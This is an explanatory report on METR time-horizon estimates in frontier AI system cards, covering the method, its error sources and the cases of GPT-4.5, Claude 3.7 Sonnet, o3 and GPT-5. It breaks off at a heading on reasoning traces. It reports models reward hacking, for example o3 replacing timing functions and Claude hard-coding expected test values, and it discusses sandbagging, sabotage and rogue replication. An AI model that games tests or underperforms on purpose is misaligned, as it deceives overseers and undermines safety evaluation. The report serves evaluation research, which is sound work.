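# METR time-horizon estimates in the system cards of frontier AI developers, 2025 to 2026

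## How METR computes a time horizon, and what a system card is for

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own and what risks follow. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2022 as the evaluation division of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and it became independent in December 2023. Its best-known measurement is the time horizon. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. An agent here means a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop.

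Some of these estimates appear in system cards. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document in which an AI developer reports the safety tests for a new model and explains its decisions about risk. It is supposed to let outsiders see why the company thought the model was safe enough to release, and with which safeguards. The launch post, usually published the same day, announces the model to customers and the press. A long time horizon appeals to customers deciding whether to buy the model, but it worries people who read the system card to judge whether the model could run a research project without supervision.

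METR has tested several models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. It also measures models after release, so an estimate may never appear in a system card. METR lists its estimates on the web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warns readers not to treat the list as complete. It has limited capacity, skips some releases, and prioritizes evaluations relevant to the risks of autonomous AI.

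### From human working time to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks. METR wrote 66 of them for the suite. These are single steps that take a software developer between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from a minute to about thirty hours. The remaining seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. One task of roughly an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading simulation run thirty times faster.

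METR measures a task's length by how long it takes humans to complete. For most of the HCAST tasks, METR used paid professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the agents, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary mean does. Failed attempts are excluded. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes among 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human time. Every RE-Bench task instead counts as eight hours, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it.

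The agent then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original paper and six in METR's later practice. A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score to pass or fail. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that large families do not dominate the result.

To these passes and failures METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes. The curve relates the probability of success to the logarithm of human time, which makes the step from one minute to two as large as the step from four hours to eight. For a task that takes a human time t, the predicted probability of success is

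p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where h is the 50% time horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. If t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by exp(b). The fitting program looks for the h and b that make the observed results most likely, separately for each agent. The 80% time horizon is the point where the same curve passes 80%, and it is always shorter.

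GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient example. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon about 26 minutes; METR restates both in its report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one. So b times (log₂ 137 − log₂ 26) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. The difference between the two base-2 logarithms is about 2.40, and b comes out at about 0.58. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, where the same slope is about 0.83.) From there the whole curve follows:

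| Human time for the task | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

This illustration uses two published, rounded points, so METR's own fit may differ a little. Two points are enough to determine the curve because it has only two parameters. The 80% horizon is a poor cross-check on the 50% horizon because both are read from the same fitted curve.

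The percentages are also averages over tasks that differ a lot. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the other half.

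The straight-line relation to log time is also in some doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, while the relation was close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The GPT-5 curve above falls from 97% to 78% between 2 and 30 minutes, where the refit found almost no rise in difficulty, so its value for a 15-minute task is less reliable than the calculation implies.

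### Where the error comes from

The largest source of error is the choice of tasks. METR estimates this error by bootstrapping. A program resamples the suite at random many times (first families, then tasks, then attempts) and refits the curve each time. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. In a March analysis of its own modeling choices, METR (2026) describes the interval as often a factor of two in both directions. Errors are correlated across models, because an easy draw of tasks raises every model's estimated horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend over several years more than the horizon of any one model, but a system card deals with only one model.

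METR has few long tasks, which weakens its estimates most for the most capable models. The critical post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons lay for much of 2025. The enlarged suite of 2026 has none over 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, declines to take the 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 literally, partly because the human times for so many of the long tasks are guesses. A few tasks can also change an estimate substantially. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

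The shape of the curve can also distort the estimate. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. These failures make the fitted slope shallower, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon. When METR's analyst replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these results were better. Reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and can double their 80% horizons, though the new estimates mostly stay within the published intervals.

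The human completion times are also uncertain. According to METR's analysis, about 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated. Correcting for that might cut frontier horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Counting failed human attempts, however, raises horizons by 28 to 47%, according to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Completion times also depend on who does the task. On real issues from one of METR's code repositories, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

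A model's time horizon depends partly on the test setup. METR tests scaffolds on a small set of development tasks before the main test, because a poor choice can greatly lower the estimate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold but, in a rough comparison, less than an hour in the Codex scaffold, which OpenAI built for its own coding product. A token budget, which caps how much text the model may process per attempt, can also lower the estimate. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so the budget probably didn't limit its result.

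Models sometimes cheat, passing a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or using a method that the instructions forbid. METR searches the runs with language models and keywords, has several people read the suspicious ones, and normally rescores cheats as failures. This changes the estimate little for a model that seldom cheats, but it mattered greatly for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours with cheats counted as failures and more than 270 hours with cheats counted as successes. Excluding the cheating attempts left several of the informative long tasks without any data. The 95% interval around the lower estimate, 5 to 40 hours, accounts for random variation in tasks and attempts but not for disagreement about what counts as a success.

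### Version 1.1, the March 2026 correction and the 16-hour limit

METR replaced its first task suite in January 2026. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15, and revised 53 others, in general because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. It also moved the tests from Vivaria, a platform it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. The move had a fairly small effect. The new tasks changed more:

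| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the suite | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023), 50% horizon | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

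GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose 55% when METR revised its task suite, although the model had not changed. Comparing a figure from a 2025 card with one from a 2026 card therefore requires checking that both use the same version of the suite. The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made progress appear faster and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepts the shift in exchange for a better suite. The revision also narrowed the intervals around the estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

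On 3 March 2026, METR corrected its fitting program, which had penalized steep slopes. Such penalties are a common statistical technique (regularization), but this one had no good justification and made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons had been overestimated. METR reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizons of weak models had tended to be underestimated. Estimates published before the correction therefore differ from later ones for a reason unrelated to the task suite.

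In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) already described version 1.1 of the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved so much of it that their results no longer distinguished them. To measure a horizon well, a suite needs plenty of tasks near that length, including some that the agent fails. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing the news site The Decoder, reports that five of the suite's 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite. Estimates above 16 hours therefore support the claim that a model's horizon is long, but not a ranking of two models that both exceed 16 hours.

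METR published a broader update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which require judgment. For instance, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The rapid gains on checkable software tasks evidently do not extend to everything that an AI researcher does.

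### What the figure does not mean

A time horizon describes how hard a task is, but it is most often misread as the length of time an agent can work unattended. One of the original paper's main authors corrects this first in a note for METR on the measure's limits, defining the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that the agent can replace at a 50% success rate. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. A long run also doesn't imply a long horizon. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour math problems in a row may run for a very long time, but METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems could be split among a thousand workers.

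An agent with a horizon of X hours fails half of the X-hour tasks, so the horizon does not show which tasks can be delegated, though people also read it that way. METR's author notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR does not publish horizons at such levels, because a 99% horizon would need around 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, with errors in well under 1% of them. Extending the GPT-5 curve shown above to that level would give a 99% horizon of about half a minute, which mainly shows how unreliable the formula is at its extremes. A doubled horizon also does not double the share of work that can be automated, since a more capable agent is likely to fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

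METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelance contractors, who have little background on the project, and says that professionals would often be quicker in their daily work. An eight-hour horizon therefore often represents less work than an experienced employee does in a day.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found broadly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. The software tasks are also self-contained, clearly specified and scored by a program. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or a limited resource, and found an average score of 3.2. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success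 rate about eight percentage points lower, after accounting for task length. But progress over time was about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, which is the paper's best evidence that the trend isn't just an artifact of tidy tasks.

Finally, the estimates are less precise than they look. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes under version 1.0, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR note reports having "no idea" whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half, and says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

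### The companies' own thresholds

The time horizon in a system card is mainly relevant to AI research automation, meaning AI doing AI research or greatly accelerating it. OpenAI and Anthropic have policies that tie safeguards to this ability.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Models at this level require stronger security. A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, shown either by an agent that surpasses human research scientists or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified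 adequate safeguards.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also had two steps. If a model reached the lower step, meaning it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic, the company had to meet its third security standard and make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. If a model reached the upper step, meaning it could speed up AI progress so much that roughly two years' worth, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, happened in one year, the company had to meet at least its fourth security standard.

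None of these thresholds is a time horizon. The closest is a checkpoint that Anthropic used as an early warning below its formal levels. To reach it, a model had to be able to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Like METR's time horizon, the checkpoint is measured by how long tasks take a person, but it has no specified success rate, and Anthropic chose its own tests to assess it.

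So a time horizon of two hours, or of twelve, triggers nothing by itself under either policy, and someone has to argue whether it implies that a model has reached a threshold. METR makes this kind of argument in its reports on OpenAI's models, but about a danger level it defined itself. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR asked whether AI might soon speed up AI researchers more than tenfold compared with no AI help, or acquire and keep the resources to run independently of human control. It treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound on practical ability, because agents had so far done worse in messy real settings than in tests. A tenfold speed-up of researchers is not the same measure as OpenAI's fivefold faster generation of models or Anthropic's two years of progress in one. A model could stay well below METR's danger level and still cross one of the companies' thresholds, particularly OpenAI's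 High threshold.

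## The first cases: GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and o3 with o4-mini

On 27 February 2025, OpenAI included a METR time horizon in the system card for GPT-4.5. METR had not yet explained the measure, so the card referred readers to a forthcoming publication. That paper came out on 19 March. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, without a time horizon in its system card. OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, after the paper was published.

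METR lists its evaluations for all three launches as partnerships with the developer. Its reports are dated 27 February (GPT-4.5), 4 April (Claude 3.7) and 16 April (o3 and o4-mini). Companies give METR access to models and tokens to run them, but METR accepts no payment for this work.

These results are history: the longest of the horizons, o3's hour and a half, is about an eighth of the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In June 2025, METR published the data behind its chart together with a report on Chinese models. In minutes, the estimates for the models that matter here were:

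| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 | 4 to 18 | 2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 | 18 to 82 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 54 | 28 to 89 | 15 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 78 | 35 to 152 | 15 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 | 46 to 169 | 20 |

GPT-4.5 is missing from these data, so its only figure here is the one in OpenAI's card.

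### GPT-4.5: about 30 minutes, in a caption

METR had seven days with GPT-4.5. According to the system card (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint (a version saved before the final model), shared some internal test results, and helped METR interpret them. METR ran "quick experiments" on its tasks for general autonomy and AI research, using a scaffold optimized for o1. That scaffold may not have been the best choice, because o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and GPT-4.5 is not.

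In a chart caption, OpenAI gives a "time horizon score" of around 30 minutes. The method was therefore in use, at least in an early form, before METR published it. The caption describes the score as an estimate of what agents can do reliably, although a 50% success rate is not what "reliably" usually means. OpenAI gives no confidence interval. METR's later interval for o1 ran from 18 to 82 minutes, and a week of quick experiments is unlikely to have produced a more precise estimate.

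METR estimated a time horizon of thirty minutes for GPT-4.5, between those of GPT-4o and o1, and noted that OpenAI's own benchmark results had ranked the three models in the same order. This agreement was probably more useful than the estimate itself, because it gave METR a check on results that OpenAI had produced alone. According to the card, METR found this kind of verification of a developer's internal results a promising direction.

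The relevant risk was model autonomy, one of several categories that OpenAI rated low, medium, high or critical under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which was still in use. After reviewing the company's own Preparedness evaluations, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated GPT-4.5 low on autonomy and medium overall. The web version of OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* includes the rule that OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place. The autonomy rating would therefore have had to be two levels higher to stop the launch. GPT-4.5 had a shorter time horizon than o1, which OpenAI had released in December, so the estimate gave no reason to expect a rating that high. It supported the decision to release GPT-4.5, but OpenAI didn't need it to make that decision.

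OpenAI wrote in the same card that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and that it did worse than o1 and two other OpenAI systems on most of the Preparedness evaluations.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet: METR's tasks, but not its figure

METR published the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic's system card did not include. The March paper by Kwa and colleagues puts it at around 50 minutes in the abstract and 59 minutes in the text. METR added the model to its public list on 4 April, more than five weeks after the model's release. The paper describes its estimates as a reasonable lower bound because METR had done limited work to get the best performance out of most models. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the same scaffolds with at most minor changes.

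However, two of the four sets of autonomy tests in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* came from METR. The autonomy tests address the risk that a model could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic considered this risk ruled out if the model fell short of the company's checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks.

One was a single task in which the model had to write an efficient program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic counted an attempt as a success if it reached 80% on F1, a score that penalizes both missed duplicates and wrong deletions. If fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded, Anthropic would treat the result as evidence against the two-to-eight-hour ability. Claude succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts, or 13%, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. The median score of 70.2% makes the result look less close, because returning the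 file unchanged scores about 67%.

The other was a modified version of four of METR's seven eight-hour RE-Bench problems. Claude averaged 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the solution the model starts with and 1 is an expert's solution. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, because the two organizations ran the tasks on different infrastructure.

Anthropic relied mainly on 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs. Each was estimated to take a person more than an hour to fix. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23% of them on average, below the threshold of 50%. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed a new capability threshold and released it under ASL-2, the second of its safety standards.

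METR's figure would have supported that conclusion. The curve through the model's two horizons in the June data predicts success on about 30% of two-hour tasks and 9% of eight-hour tasks. Even the top of METR's interval, 89 minutes, is below two hours. The figure would have been useful in the card because it is based on far more tasks than Anthropic's tests and comes from an outside body, but METR published it only after the launch.

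In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card's section on outside assessments, Anthropic says the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model before deployment. Anthropic also sent its capabilities report to both institutes and METR and asked for feedback. The section does not mention METR having access to the model or describe METR's feedback.

### o3 and o4-mini: longer horizons and a cheating model

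METR's work on o3 and o4-mini lasted 15 days, about twice as long as its work on GPT-4.5. In the joint system card, OpenAI (2025) reports that, as before, METR tested earlier checkpoints and received some internal results. This time OpenAI linked to METR's full report and labeled the passage as its own summary of that report.

The card gives horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. METR had updated its tasks, and OpenAI warned that the results were not directly comparable with METR's earlier ones. Those include the 30-minute figure OpenAI had published for GPT-4.5 seven weeks before, so readers can't use the two cards to work out how much longer o3's horizon was.

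The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is sounder. In the forum discussion *METR’s preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a METR employee explained that METR had retested Claude on the updated tasks, which produced the 54-minute estimate, and had also run the new OpenAI models on the old tasks to place them on its trend line. However, a reader pointed out that o3 seemed to have a budget of 16 million tokens per attempt and Claude only 2 million. The employee replied that METR had chosen 2 million as enough to avoid limiting a model and mostly did not expect more tokens to help, but that this choice might be out of date.

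The lead also shrinks at an 80% success rate, where o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both have time horizons of 15 minutes and o3 has one of 20 minutes. The new models were better mainly at tasks that they still failed fairly often, so their advantage is smaller for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

According to OpenAI's summary, o3 and o4-mini exceeded other public models and METR's projections from earlier trends. A commenter in the forum discussion calculated that if horizons kept doubling every three and a half months, as they had over the previous year, they would reach 16 hours in about 12 months, and METR would then no longer be able to measure them with its tasks. METR posted its notice about the 16-hour limit on 8 May 2026, less than 13 months after the launch of o3.

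METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of all attempts. The rate varied a lot between tasks. In one RE-Bench problem, the agent has to make an operation on a graphics processor run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts o3 successfully tampered with the scoring instead. For example, it replaced the functions that measured the running time so that they recorded almost no time. METR scored successful cheats as zero.

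The overall cheating rate was 1%, but the cheating was concentrated in the tasks that matter most for a long horizon. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a June follow-up, reports that o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, the larger and mostly easier collection. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every attempt. METR suggested that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted it to try. The greater difficulty of the tasks or the different scaffolds might also explain the gap.

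METR saw similar behavior in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and regarded it as a general problem, not limited to one developer. In an example from Anthropic's card, Claude made a training program seven times faster by legitimate means, beating the human result of four times. Its further changes then broke some of the tests. Claude detected the test conditions and wrote in the expected values instead of going back to the working version, and the final program was slower than the legitimate one.

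Cheating also raises the worry that the estimated time horizon is too short, because a model that manipulates a test to score higher might also score lower on purpose, which is called sandbagging. METR noticed nothing in o3's outputs that suggested this. But OpenAI's summary adds that sandbagging would not necessarily show in the outputs, and that detecting it reliably would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning. METR later wrote that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging". This weakens the o3 figure as safety evidence more than the confidence interval does, because sandbagging would shift the whole estimate.

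OpenAI put METR's results under the heading of autonomous capabilities, and METR did not think they showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. The launch was the first under the second version of the Preparedness Framework, in which the closest category is AI self-improvement. The Safety Advisory Group decided that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the High level in that category or in the other two, biological and chemical capability and cybersecurity. As with GPT-4.5, the group had reviewed OpenAI's own Preparedness evaluations. *Strengthening safety with external testing*, a later OpenAI account, describes independent tests such as METR's time horizon as a supplement to those evaluations, which fits the two cards of early 2025. OpenAI did not specify in either card's METR passage what time horizon would be too long, or how many minutes would correspond to a given level of risk.

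### How much METR could check

METR now describes one to two weeks as the minimum for a typical time-horizon evaluation. About a thousand runs should in theory take only a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and METR has to restart runs. METR had only seven days with GPT-4.5, the bottom of its one-to-two-week range. It had 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, just above the range, but had to evaluate two models in that time.

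Both OpenAI cards include the same reservation, which concerns the kind of access more than the number of days. Tests of a fully trained model "only allow third parties to make limited safety assurances". Stronger assurances might require testing during development, testing for sandbagging, and allowing for known elicitation gaps (differences between what a model did in the test and what it could do with better prompts and tools). An extra week would have helped with elicitation gaps but done little about the other two, which depend on what a company lets outsiders see and when.

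Other critics objected to the pace of OpenAI's testing in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development security tests come under pressure* quotes a former technical employee who called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the final model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to the efficiency of automated tests. Both cards attribute METR's figures to earlier checkpoints. If these were nearly identical to the released models, the horizons apply to the released models as well. Neither METR passage compares the two versions on the same tasks, which would show whether they do.

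OpenAI gave METR more access and information for its next major launch, GPT-5 in August. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR could use AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results might be misleading.

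## GPT-5: a figure of about two hours inside a risk argument

OpenAI's cards for GPT-4.5 and for o3 and o4-mini gave METR's time horizons with little explanation of what they implied about risk. That changed with GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August 2025. In section 6.1.3.7 of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the horizon is one step in an argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. (At the launch this was section 5.1.3.7. OpenAI added a chapter on reasoning traces in April 2026, which shifted the numbers.)

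GPT-5 is several models. In ChatGPT, a router sends easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking. METR tested the reasoning model, as METR's Lucas Sato confirmed to a reader. OpenAI also sold GPT-5 pro, which runs the same reasoning model with extra computation in parallel. OpenAI considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a strong proxy, so it did not repeat its safety tests on GPT-5 pro except in biology, where the model was close to a threshold. METR's estimate therefore does not cover the strongest version that customers could buy on launch day, and the extra computation might well have produced a longer horizon.

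METR had three weeks for this evaluation, compared with 15 days for o3 and o4-mini together. OpenAI gave METR all the key background information it asked for and, in some assessments, access to the model's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out its answer.

### Four conclusions and one estimate

METR reached four conclusions, all tentative:

- GPT-5 is unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold.
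- It is unlikely to be able to mislead researchers strategically about its abilities to a significant degree, for example by sandbagging, or to sabotage further AI development.
- It is unlikely to be capable of rogue replication, which means acquiring and keeping the resources to run independently of human control.
- All of this holds with some margin, and would probably still hold after a further improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

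In the card, OpenAI puts GPT-5's 50% time horizon at around 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, and o3's at 1 hour 30 minutes. METR's own figure for GPT-5 is 2 hours 17 minutes. The card gives no reason for the two-minute difference, which is negligible given the width of the interval and probably due to rounding, since OpenAI also gives o3's 92 minutes as an hour and a half.

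Set out in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. GPT-5's measured horizon is a little over two hours, about where the trend in earlier models predicted.
2. A tenfold research speed-up, strategic sabotage or rogue replication would require abilities far beyond that.
3. The test did not badly underestimate the model. Its tasks left room for a higher score, and the reasoning traces show little sign that the model held back.
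4. OpenAI, which knows how it trained the model, knows of nothing that would make the measurement misleading.
5. GPT-5 is therefore unlikely to pose these risks, and so is a slightly better model.

The time horizon supports only the first step directly. The rest depends on METR's judgment, its reading of the traces and OpenAI's word.

### Two hours against forty

METR's own report on GPT-5 gives numbers for "far beyond". METR would start to worry at a 50% horizon of roughly 40 hours or an 80% horizon of roughly 8 hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% horizon of 26 minutes were each about an eighteenth of those levels. The top of the interval in the card is about a ninth of 40 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimates the horizon on a larger task suite, puts the top of the interval at 480 minutes (8 hours), a fifth of 40 hours.

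A rough calculation shows why a two-hour horizon is far from a tenfold speed-up. Suppose an agent attempts everything a researcher would otherwise do, takes no time over it, and leaves the researcher to redo whatever it gets wrong. If it succeeds half the time, the researcher still does half the work, so the speed-up is at most twofold. A tenfold speed-up needs a success rate of at least 90%, even if checking takes no time. On the curve through GPT-5's two published horizons, the model reaches 90% only on tasks of about ten minutes. The curve isn't very reliable for tasks that short, but few research projects consist of ten-minute tasks.

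METR also had evidence that its kind of test overstates what AI agents can do. In the summer of 2025, it published a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own repositories, using AI tools for only some tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, although the developers believed that AI was making them faster. METR then ran an agent on a small set of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed a manual review. The trial covered tools from early 2025, not GPT-5, and METR calls the result a snapshot of one setting. Still, a tenfold speed-up within a few months of that result would have been a remarkable change.

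The 40-hour level is a judgment, since METR had no AI system with these abilities to calibrate it against. It also fits some risks better than others. Speeding up research and replicating independently both take a lot of competent work, so a measure of how much work an agent can do is clearly relevant. But sabotage can be brief, and a model that plants one subtle error in a training program might do serious damage without ever completing a 40-hour task. METR left general sabotage out of its next report on an OpenAI model because it had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to assess and thought a convincing assessment might require much deeper collaboration with the developer.

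The margin in the fourth conclusion is narrower than the gap between 2 hours and 40 hours, because the conclusion covers only one more increase like the one from o3 to GPT-5. The horizon grew by a factor of 1.5 between those models, in just under four months. Another such increase would bring it to about 3 hours 20 minutes, and it would take about seven to reach 40 hours. It would get there in early 2028 if it doubled every seven months, the long-run rate, but around the end of 2026 if it doubled every four months, as it had for more recent models.

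METR later found a flaw in how it had defined the margin. It says in a footnote to its next report that such forecasts should ideally refer to inputs, such as calendar time or computing power, to avoid circularity. A promise about small improvements is useful only if someone knows that the next improvement will be small. Horizons grew quickly. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its list in February 2026, six months after the GPT-5 launch, and its estimate for that model, as corrected in March, is about 12 hours. Its estimate for GPT-5 on the same suite, before the correction, was about three and a half hours.

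### Could the test have underestimated GPT-5?

If GPT-5 had solved every solvable task, its score would have shown the limit of the suite instead of the limit of the model. OpenAI concedes in the card that GPT-5 may have been getting close to this point. METR replied that it had found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed and that, after classifying the causes of failure, it was confident the model could not do. Seven is a small share of the suite's 170 tasks, but it means that a better model could have scored higher.

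Faulty tasks also lower a model's score. METR reports that GPT-5's horizon rose by about 28% when it later dropped seven tasks it had identified as problematic (not the earlier seven, which it considered sound). That would make the horizon just under three hours, well within the original interval.

The token budget may also have limited GPT-5's performance. METR's report on the model notes that its success rate jumped at the very end of runs and had not completely leveled off as it used more tokens. The jump could have a less interesting explanation, which METR gave in its next report for some of the models it had tested. METR's scaffold reminds a model to submit its solution when the tokens are nearly gone, and the model then submits work it had already finished.

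These corrections would change the estimate by tens of percent. The estimate would have to be too low by a factor of nearly 18 to overturn the conclusion about a tenfold speed-up. Ordinary measurement error is unlikely to be that large, but a model that deliberately underperformed could cause such an underestimate.

### What the reasoning traces showed

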